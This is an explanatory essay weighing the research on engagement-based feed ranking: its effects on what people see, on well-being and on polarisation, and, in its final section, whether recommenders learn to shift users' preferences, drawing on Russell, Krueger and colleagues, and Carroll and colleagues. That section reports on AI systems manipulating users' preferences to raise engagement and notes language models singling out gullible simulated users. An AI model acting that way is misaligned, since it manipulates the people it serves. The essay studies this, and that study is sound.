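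This is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it causally, and the data on replies are thin. They recorded 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up over nine-tenths of the engagement, and users were more likely to like or repost content they agreed with. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since said that the company no longer favours replies as it did, so the figures describe the feed of 2024 (post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

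A mismatch of values is also less direct evidence than a participant saying "no" to a particular tweet, because a person can rank tradition low and still want to read about a royal wedding. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by declared values differ greatly from engagement-driven ones, though Epstein himself told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers.

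### Whether surveys can be trusted

Both studies rely on what people say about themselves, and people misreport. They forget, tire of long questionnaires (such as several questions on each of twenty tweets), and want to look good. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, who said that divisive posts spread widely and shouldn't. They may have meant it, but it is also the socially acceptable answer.

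In an experiment on news articles, recommendations differed depending on which preferences people were asked about. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of a set of articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each kind of answer and tested both with 6,488 new participants, including a control group that got random articles. The recommender for actual preferences leaned towards a celebrity paternity scandal, and the one for ideal preferences leaned towards personal finance tips.

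The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have chosen different articles. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. On a seven-point scale, readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 vs. 3.52), but the "ideal" articles left them feeling better off (3.91 vs. 3.20) and more satisfied with how they had spent their time (4.26 vs. 3.87). They also said they would pay more for the "ideal" service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

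Khambatta and colleagues show that clicking on an article, enjoying it and approving of it don't always go together, and a log of clicks doesn't show which of these a person would put first. A sceptic could object that the stated ideals and the ratings both measured what people consider respectable. Someone who calls finance tips their ideal reading will probably also call them time well spent, and nobody in the study had to pay for anything. The enjoyment scores partly support this objection, since people had more fun with the article that an engagement-based feed would have picked.

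The suspicion that people only want to look good fits the Twitter audit less well. Participants who were trying to seem fair-minded would have asked for more civil tweets from their opponents. Instead, they asked for fewer tweets from their opponents and were content to keep seeing hostility towards those opponents. Survey answers also seem to carry some information about later behaviour. Milli and colleagues report that the platform experts at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that using post-level surveys in ranking can improve user retention. That would be surprising if people answered mostly out of politeness.

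### Self-control and collective traps

Better evidence comes from choices in which people restrict themselves or have money at stake. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them limit their future screen time. Nobody paid them to set limits, but being able to do so reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Someone content with how much they scrolled would have no reason to set limits, so the same person's behaviour gives conflicting evidence about what they want.

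The researchers also paid some participants to use the apps less for a few weeks. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The researchers estimate, using an economic model fitted to the results, that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16% does, and it leaves more than two-thirds of use unexplained by self-control problems. Participants did not fully foresee their own lapses, unlike the reflective self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, so some may well have kept using apps after it stopped being worth it to them.

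People can also use a product without any lapse of self-control and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual reading of revealed preference, the apps were worth that much to them. But participants were willing to pay an average of $28 to have both themselves and the other students deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

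The two answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations, but would miss much less if everyone else left too. Opening TikTok every day shows that a student prefers using it to being left out, not whether they would prefer a campus without it. A better ranking formula might make time on the app more pleasant, but a student who left alone would still be left out. College students probably lose more by leaving alone than most people would, because so much of their social life depends on the same few apps, so the dollar figures may not apply to older users.

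## How much harm has engagement ranking been shown to do?

People can enjoy a feed that harms them or dislike much of one that doesn't, so researchers studying the harm from engagement-based ranking have to measure its effects on people as well as the posts it shows. Some experiments replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, which tests the ranking. Others keep the ranked feed but add or remove one type of post, which tests the effect of that content. In a third kind, researchers pay people to leave the platform, which removes the ranking along with the friends, messages and advertisements. In public arguments, people often quote a result from one of these designs as if it came from another.

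### What ranking changes in the feed

Ranking changes what people see. The Twitter audit by Milli's group found that political posts were angrier in the ranked feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred American users would have seen in each of X's two feeds, algorithmic and chronological, in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often.

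Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users saw less uncivil content, as critics of engagement ranking would predict, but more content from untrustworthy sources. One likely reason is that Facebook's formula included quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so the experiment didn't test engagement ranking alone.

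There is only weak evidence for the popular idea that ranking seals people into political bubbles. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds from the Twitter audit, using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning participants. It measured how far people on the same side saw the same accounts, with 0 meaning no sorting by party. The chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed 0.06, so the accounts people had chosen to follow divided them more than the algorithm did. For Facebook, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that the evidence of ranking increasing segregation depends on giving each website a single political score. That method counts a strongly partisan YouTube video as moderate because YouTube as a whole is mixed. Scoring individual links makes the difference disappear.

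### The 2020 election experiments

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting users to either their usual ranked feed or a chronological one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Those who got the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the ranking increased engagement. The researchers found no significant change in people's positions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

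The samples were large enough for the experiment to detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD, which would move a typical person past only about 1% of others in a ranking from least to most polarised. The result therefore rules out a large effect of switching off the ranked feed for a few months.

Two related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Those users then saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The other experiment removed reshared posts and also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

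Researchers then disputed what the chronological feed had been compared with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, some of which pushed down untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

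Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study and had not affected the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and election day came 40 days into a 91-day experiment. But it suggests that the changes account for much, but perhaps not all, of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

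The dispute also weakens the result on attitudes somewhat. Participants with the ranked feed used an unusually restrained version for much of the study, so we can learn less from the experiment about the ordinary one. Bagchi and colleagues add that some Facebook employees say the company later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth. It is less clear whether Meta had been open about the changes. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

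### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Reordering a whole feed changes many things at once, and some effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested one kind of content, hostile political posts. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign, who installed a browser extension so that the experiment didn't need the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

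After three days with no changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other it inserted extra ones, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

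The researchers equate these changes with three years or more of the rise in American polarisation. That sounds like a lot mainly because the national average moves slowly, by about 0.7 degrees a year on their comparison. The estimates are also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a warming as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards.

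So hostile posts seem to make people like the other party less, at least for a while. It's less clear how much of this effect comes from engagement ranking, because the extension removed nearly all hostile posts, including many that a chronological feed would also have shown. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so ranking may spread hostility partly by favouring politics in general.

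The calmer feed had no statistically significant effect on engagement, which Piccardi and colleagues take as a sign that a platform could adopt it without losing much engagement. But participants with the calmer feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a relative fall of about 16%. The sample was too small to tell whether that fall was real. If it was, it would matter to a company that launches changes for tiny gains in activity.

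A larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also found a reduction in affective polarisation. It tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 users on three platforms over six months. Its length makes it less likely that the effect depends on one tense week before an election.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Gauthier's team tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithm and the rest had not, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning it on and of turning it off.

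| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Low well-being | +0.03 SD (not significant) | +0.01 SD (not significant) |

An increase of 0.12 SD would move a person from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Switching on the algorithm also raised the proportion who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from about 20% to 25%. The algorithm did not make people identify more strongly with a party or dislike the other party more.

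Turning the algorithm off did not make people less conservative, even though turning it on seemed to make them more so. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those accounts remain in a person's chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. This could also help explain why Facebook's chronological feed left attitudes unchanged in 2020, since participants had already spent years following accounts the ranking had shown them.

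This explanation is plausible, but differences between the groups could also account for the results. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated than the others, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results for switching engagement ranking on also come from only about 1,200 people, with most of the change among Republicans and independents.

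It's also unclear whether engagement was responsible. In Efstratiou and colleagues' matched group of 376 people, Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for attention from Musk, verification and how agitating the accounts' posts were. An engagement objective could explain why ranking favoured agitating posts, but it may not explain the owner's prominence. Whether a shift to the right counts as harm depends partly on one's politics, though people of any party might object to a feed changing their opinions without their knowledge.

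### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence on well-being comes from experiments in which people stop using a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day on average, and users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Compared with the control group, their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news.

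Allcott and a larger team repeated the test before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Either improvement would move a typical person past about 2% of others. The gains appeared mainly among people over 35 for Facebook and women under 25 for Instagram, but the researchers looked for these patterns after the fact, so they are less reliable than the averages.

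These large randomised experiments found effects in the same direction, so a small benefit from leaving a platform is fairly credible. However, participants knew they had given up a platform, and some may have felt better because they expected to. The weeks before an American election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media.

The deactivation experiments can't show how much of the benefit came from escaping the ranking, because deactivation removes everything else too. The X experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. Participants who switched to a chronological feed reported no improvement in well-being, and the estimate was precise enough to make a gain of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely. If that holds for other platforms, much of the harm may come from something other than the order of the posts, such as lost time or comparisons with friends.

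Deactivating Facebook in the 2018 experiment also reduced a combined index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD. Much of that change came from one question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook changes what news people see almost by definition. How warmly people felt towards the two parties did not change significantly.

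### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. The deactivation experiments do little to settle this because their participants were adults.

A strong study on Haidt's side uses the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole campuses joined at about the same time, the study also captures harm to students through their friends' use, which an experiment on scattered individuals would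 miss.

But Facebook did not introduce its news feed until September 2006, after it had reached the colleges. Students visited one another's profiles, and the evidence suggests they felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with other students. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm young people's mental health without engagement-based ranking. It doesn't show whether ranking makes the harm worse, and students in 2005 differ in many ways from thirteen-year-olds with smartphones.

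Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06, so teenagers one standard deviation apart in their use would differ by about 0.06 standard deviations in well-being. Technology use may not cause even this small difference, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

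Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that such averages mix television with Instagram and boys with girls, and that the association is considerably stronger for girls and social media. This is a fair objection to treating 0.4% as conclusive, but a correlation among girls still doesn't establish cause and effect. An average can also hide serious harm to a small number of vulnerable teenagers, which neither study was designed to detect. The evidence gives some reason for concern about teenagers' use of social media, but very little of it is about ranking.

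### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

In the late 2010s, critics argued that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos, because increasingly shocking material kept them watching. An influential 2020 audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This showed that some viewers had moved towards more extreme videos, but not that recommendations were the cause.

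Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to track what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for about four-fifths of the time spent on extremist channels. Most viewers of these channels already scored high on measures of racial or gender resentment, and they typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who didn't subscribe to such channels, and those people seldom clicked when it did.

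YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline material, so data from 2020 can't show that the earlier system was harmless. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found that far-right videos had a small audience and that recommendations did not systematically drive people to them. In a later study, the same group gave pairs of automated accounts a real user's viewing history, then had one account keep copying the user while the other followed only recommendations. On average, the account that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan, especially when the user watched a lot of partisan material.

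These studies measured what people watched. Naijia Liu and colleagues also tested whether recommendations changed people's opinions. Nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers could slant. Heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on policy attitudes, at least over a short period.

The evidence is therefore mostly against the claim that YouTube commonly turns moderate viewers into extremists, but it's less reassuring about rare cases. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6% is about seven people, too few to show how such viewers usually begin, and a tiny fraction of YouTube's audience is still many people. Recommending more extremist videos to people who already subscribe to extremist channels may also do harm, even if recommendations didn't first lead them there.

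### What experiments on individuals can miss

As Milli and colleagues point out, many of these experiments, like platforms' own A/B tests, can't detect how ranking changes what people post. That effect could be large.

Suppose that 10% of posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking, and that ranking raises their share of each feed by half, to 15%. Authors notice that anger spreads and write more angry posts, until 20% of all posts are angry. Angry posts now make up 30% of what people see in ranked feeds, and 20% of what people see if an experimenter moves them to a chronological feed. The experiment measures a difference of 10 percentage points, but ranking has raised the share in ordinary feeds by 20 points, from 10% to 30%.

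Efstratiou and colleagues report a correlation between agitating posts and reach on Twitter, which suggests that authors do have this incentive. It doesn't show how many respond to it. People also affect one another offline. Someone whose feed becomes calmer may still hear the same angry opinions at dinner from a brother whose feed hasn't changed.

The 2020 experiments also did not test how effects change over many years. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.03 SD a year, and the experiments could barely have detected an effect as large as an average year's rise. A smaller effect could still matter if it built up over a decade, but it could just as well fade as people got used to the feed.

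Better experiments would help, but they depend on access to platforms. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), notes that researchers generally need a platform's collaboration to test its features, and they rarely get it. Working with Meta gave researchers very large samples, but the company changed the feed partway through. Gauthier's team worked independently but had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. Randomising whole towns or schools would capture more of the effects people have on each other, but researchers can seldom do that without a platform's help.

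None of this is evidence of harm. Any effect that the experiments missed could be harmful or beneficial, and there may be no such effect. For example, if ranking rewarded clear explanations, authors would write more of them, and people with chronological feeds would benefit too, so the experiment would understate the good that ranking did. If the experiments were too short, they don't prove that ranking is safe, but the claim that it does harm still needs other evidence.

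Long-term trends make social media an unlikely main cause of polarisation, though it may have added to it since 2012. Polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before social media. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. They also found no consistent rise across other rich countries, although people there use the same platforms.

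### Which claims have the best support?

From the strongest evidence to the weakest, the main claims rank as follows:

1. Ranking changes what people see. Audits and randomised experiments agree on this, and Northwestern University (2026) reports from a Bluesky experiment that ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do. The direction varies, since Facebook's ranking reduced some kinds of bad content.
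2. Leaving Facebook or Instagram makes adults feel slightly better on average. The experiments are large, but they test the whole product.
3. Showing people fewer hostile political posts makes them slightly warmer towards the other party. Two field experiments support this. They show what a different feed could achieve more clearly than what engagement ranking has done.
4. X's algorithm moved some users' political opinions to the right. This rests on one good experiment from one summer, and the cause may not have been the engagement objective.
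5. Engagement ranking has damaged teenagers' mental health. Researchers still dispute the effect of social media as a whole, and almost no evidence separates out the ranking.
6. Engagement ranking is a main cause of political polarisation. The direct tests found no such effect and the long-term trends fit badly, though a modest contribution remains possible.
7. YouTube's recommendations commonly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. The best viewing data point the other way.

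## Does an engagement optimiser learn to change its users?

Experiments on feeds mostly test whether ranking changes people. A separate question is whether a recommender can learn to change people because the change raises its score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claims in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this already happens. He argues that the way to maximise clicks is to make users more predictable, not just to find what they already like. He says people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

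A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving them. Users may welcome some shifts, such as a taste for jazz picked up from a music app. Russell's claim holds only if an engagement optimiser gains from shifting its users' preferences and real recommenders have learned how to do it. Whether a system gains depends largely on how far into the future its objective counts engagement.

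### Why the horizon matters

A myopic system maximises the response to the next item, while a long-horizon system maximises the total response over many future interactions. Suppose a news app shows a reader one story a day for two days. She clicks on local news 50% of the time. She clicks on stories about a celebrity feud 40% of the time, but seeing one makes her curious and raises her chance of clicking on another the next day to 80%.

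| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Local news | Local news | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Local news | Feud | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Local news | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Feud | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

The myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows local news on both days. The long-horizon system shows the feud, giving up 0.1 of a click on the first day to gain 0.3 on the second. It needs no concept of curiosity to do this, only a learned link between feud stories today and more clicks tomorrow. Showing the feud still gets more weighted clicks overall if the designers give tomorrow's clicks less weight than today's, as long as that weight is more than a third of today's.

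A myopic system can still change the reader. If she starts with a 55% chance of clicking on the feud, the system shows it on the first day because it is the item she is most likely to click that day. Her curiosity then grows, and the system shows the feud again. But it would have made the same first choice if the story had no effect on her interests. The shift is a side effect of choosing the most clickable item each day, whereas a long-horizon system can accept fewer clicks today to cause a shift that brings more clicks later.

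A change in users that raises engagement may leave them dissatisfied. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulates a network whose members either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing better. Members ask the recommender for a new neighbour only when their current one cheats, so a rule that always recommended cheats produced the most requests, and a rule that recommended cooperators produced the fewest. If engagement means these requests, a recommender can raise it by giving members more to complain about. Recommenders trained to maximise requests usually left the network worse off than those trained to increase cooperation.

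X's published ranking formula is mostly myopic, since it scores each post by the viewer's predicted response to it. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards reinforcement learning on long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

### How a myopic system can acquire the incentive

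Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that even when a recommender is kept myopic to remove the incentive to change its users, a change in the training method can bring that incentive back. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes, as when a recommender drives away the users whose clicks it predicts badly. The researchers call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the shift would improve the system's score but the training method doesn't lead the system to exploit it. A different method can reveal the incentive even if the objective stays the same.

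In one of two small tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is always zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, that guess is worse, but the other number stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. This is close to what Russell describes, because the program can improve its score by making its own task more predictable.

In the other test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always defects scores −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates scores 0. The researchers trained the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect.

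With ordinary training, programs almost always behaved as intended in both tests. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which tunes programs by training many copies at once and periodically replacing the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates from the best-scoring fifth. If a copy happens to cooperate for a few rounds, it benefits from that cooperation in later rounds, so it scores well at the next comparison and is duplicated. No program has to look ahead, because selection favours those whose earlier moves raised their later scores. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

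Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It tended to repeat its last move, so it mostly tried cooperating just after it had cooperated, when scores are higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose objective was to predict which article a user would click. Showing a user a type of article at the top always increased their interest in it. Users also became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved the predictions faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed sooner. In most runs, a single type of user eventually dominated.

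The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so its existence is not evidence about real readers. They found that switching to population-based training increased the drift, even though the objective stayed the same. At equal accuracy, this method caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. So if today's recommenders are too weak to exploit such an incentive, that is only limited reassurance about better ones.

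They also tried to remedy this by rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that one program's investment benefited the next program to arrive. This largely worked in the two small tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

A company that keeps whichever feed does best in an A/B test also selects between systems from outside. The test follows the same users throughout, so if a new version changes their interests in the first week and that brings more clicks in the second, those clicks count in the new version's favour. Selection could therefore favour versions that shift preferences even when each version's formula is myopic. Krueger's team did not test this, and a week or two may be too short for people's interests to change much.

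### What happened to simulated users

Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders in a 2022 paper. They represented a user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, so that an item is worth most to a user whose preferences point the same way. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, usually a good match. The user's preferences then move towards ones that the recommender seems likely to satisfy, though the user also gives some weight to current tastes. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

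The simulated users began at around 130 degrees on the circle. The researchers made users choose less randomly near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees. Users there reliably pick the best match on offer, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users to those parts of the circle.

To judge the results, the researchers chose two "safe shifts" in preferences that they had some reason to trust, and treated large departures from these as suspect. They didn't try to define a good shift. One safe shift was no change at all. The other, which they called the natural shift, was the change that would occur if a recommender showed items at random. They then evaluated the items each user picked according to the user's initial preferences, and according to the preferences the natural shift would have produced.

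| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender got the most engagement and gathered users into one small region of the circle. The items users chose over the whole run had a slightly negative total value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. On the summed score, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the myopic system, which did 40% worse than the system with a penalty for unsafe shifts.

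The second gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise the same three quantities that make up the score. The comparison between the two unpenalised systems is more informative, because neither was trained on the full score. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that a long-horizon system can find and use such an opportunity, but not how often one arises with real users.

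The penalty also cut engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but by only about 8% compared with the myopic system.

A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model of users from 10,000 short records of what simulated users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the unpenalised one's score, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A company that relied on such a model before launching a feed might notice a harmful shift but underestimate its size.

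### Whose preferences should count?

The natural shift is an odd standard, since nobody forms their tastes by reading random posts. Carroll and colleagues offer it only as an approximation to having no recommender, but a better standard has proved hard to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of judging a system that can change what people want, and found that each either allows objectionable influence or forbids too much.

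The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 now and at +100 once he believed them. Suppose the designers add up his ratings as he gives them, which is roughly what reinforcement learning on engagement does. After one step, influencing him has lowered the total by 100 points. After two steps the loss is made up, and from the third step the total is higher than if the system had left him alone. The paper proves a more general version for simple cases where the user has two possible sets of preferences and the change can't be reversed. If the new preferences yield a higher average reward than the best the system could do without changing the user, then changing the user always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

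A short horizon does not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it increases engagement immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks at first but later makes users distrust the recommendations. A myopic system will always select it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

Instead of adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the designers could go by his initial preferences, which would protect him from conversion. But if the system first meets him when he is already a conspiracy theorist, under the same rule it would keep him one, and convert him back if he changed his mind. Initial preferences can also be a poor guide to a person's happiness. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system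 that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Going by Bob's final preferences is worse, because if the system manipulates him successfully, he will approve of the result. Going by the preferences he would have developed without the system allows him to change, but it gives up on helping him develop better ones than that, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The designers could decide which preferences are right, but that is the moral judgement they hoped to avoid. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of Bob would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in his case rules out every action.

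A neutral standard is hard to find because very different cases can have the same ratings. Suppose the system could persuade Bob to take up running, which he hates at first (−100) and then loves (+100). Many people would call that good advice, yet the arithmetic is the same as for the conspiracy theories. The two cases differ in something the ratings leave out, such as whether the system deceived him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone.

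The invented examples show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not that failure is common. The paper takes a cautiously optimistic view because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled the theory. The problem arises even for designers who care only about users' welfare, and a company that profits from engagement has less reason to be careful.

### Is it happening on real platforms?

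The simulations support Russell's mechanism for long-horizon systems, but he describes algorithms that maximise clicks. An ordinary click maximiser optimises only for immediate clicks, so it isn't directly rewarded for making a user more predictable later. Predictability alone also doesn't produce clicks, since a user may predictably ignore everything.

A long-horizon recommender would still have to discover that changing its users' interests can increase engagement. The effect of a slow change in someone's interests is hard to detect among everything else that affects what they click, while matching items to their present interests increases engagement quickly and obviously. Language models have learned to single out gullible users during training, but those users were simulated too.

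Field evidence exists for parts of the process. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break it into three links:

- What people engage with affects what the recommender shows them. Automated accounts that watch one kind of video on YouTube or TikTok tend to get more of it.
- What people see affects what they think. Facebook once changed the emotions that users expressed in their posts by altering their feeds. Most media effects are small, though, and many people see little political material.
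- What people think affects what they engage with. People tend to prefer material that they agree with, but usually only weakly.

The last link in Russell's account, that people with extreme views are easier to predict, is the most doubtful. Strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with the other side. In one study that Stray and colleagues cite, people who had visited white supremacist websites were twice as likely to visit the *New York Times* site that month as people who had visited Yahoo News. They may have read it selectively or to sneer at it, and if they reliably sneer, they are still predictable. But the finding doesn't fit well with the simple picture of extremists clicking on more extreme content.

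Stray and colleagues think all three links probably exist in some form. They knew of no recommender study that had measured the whole loop on real users. The available studies measured engagement, exposure and opinion too differently for their results to be simply combined.

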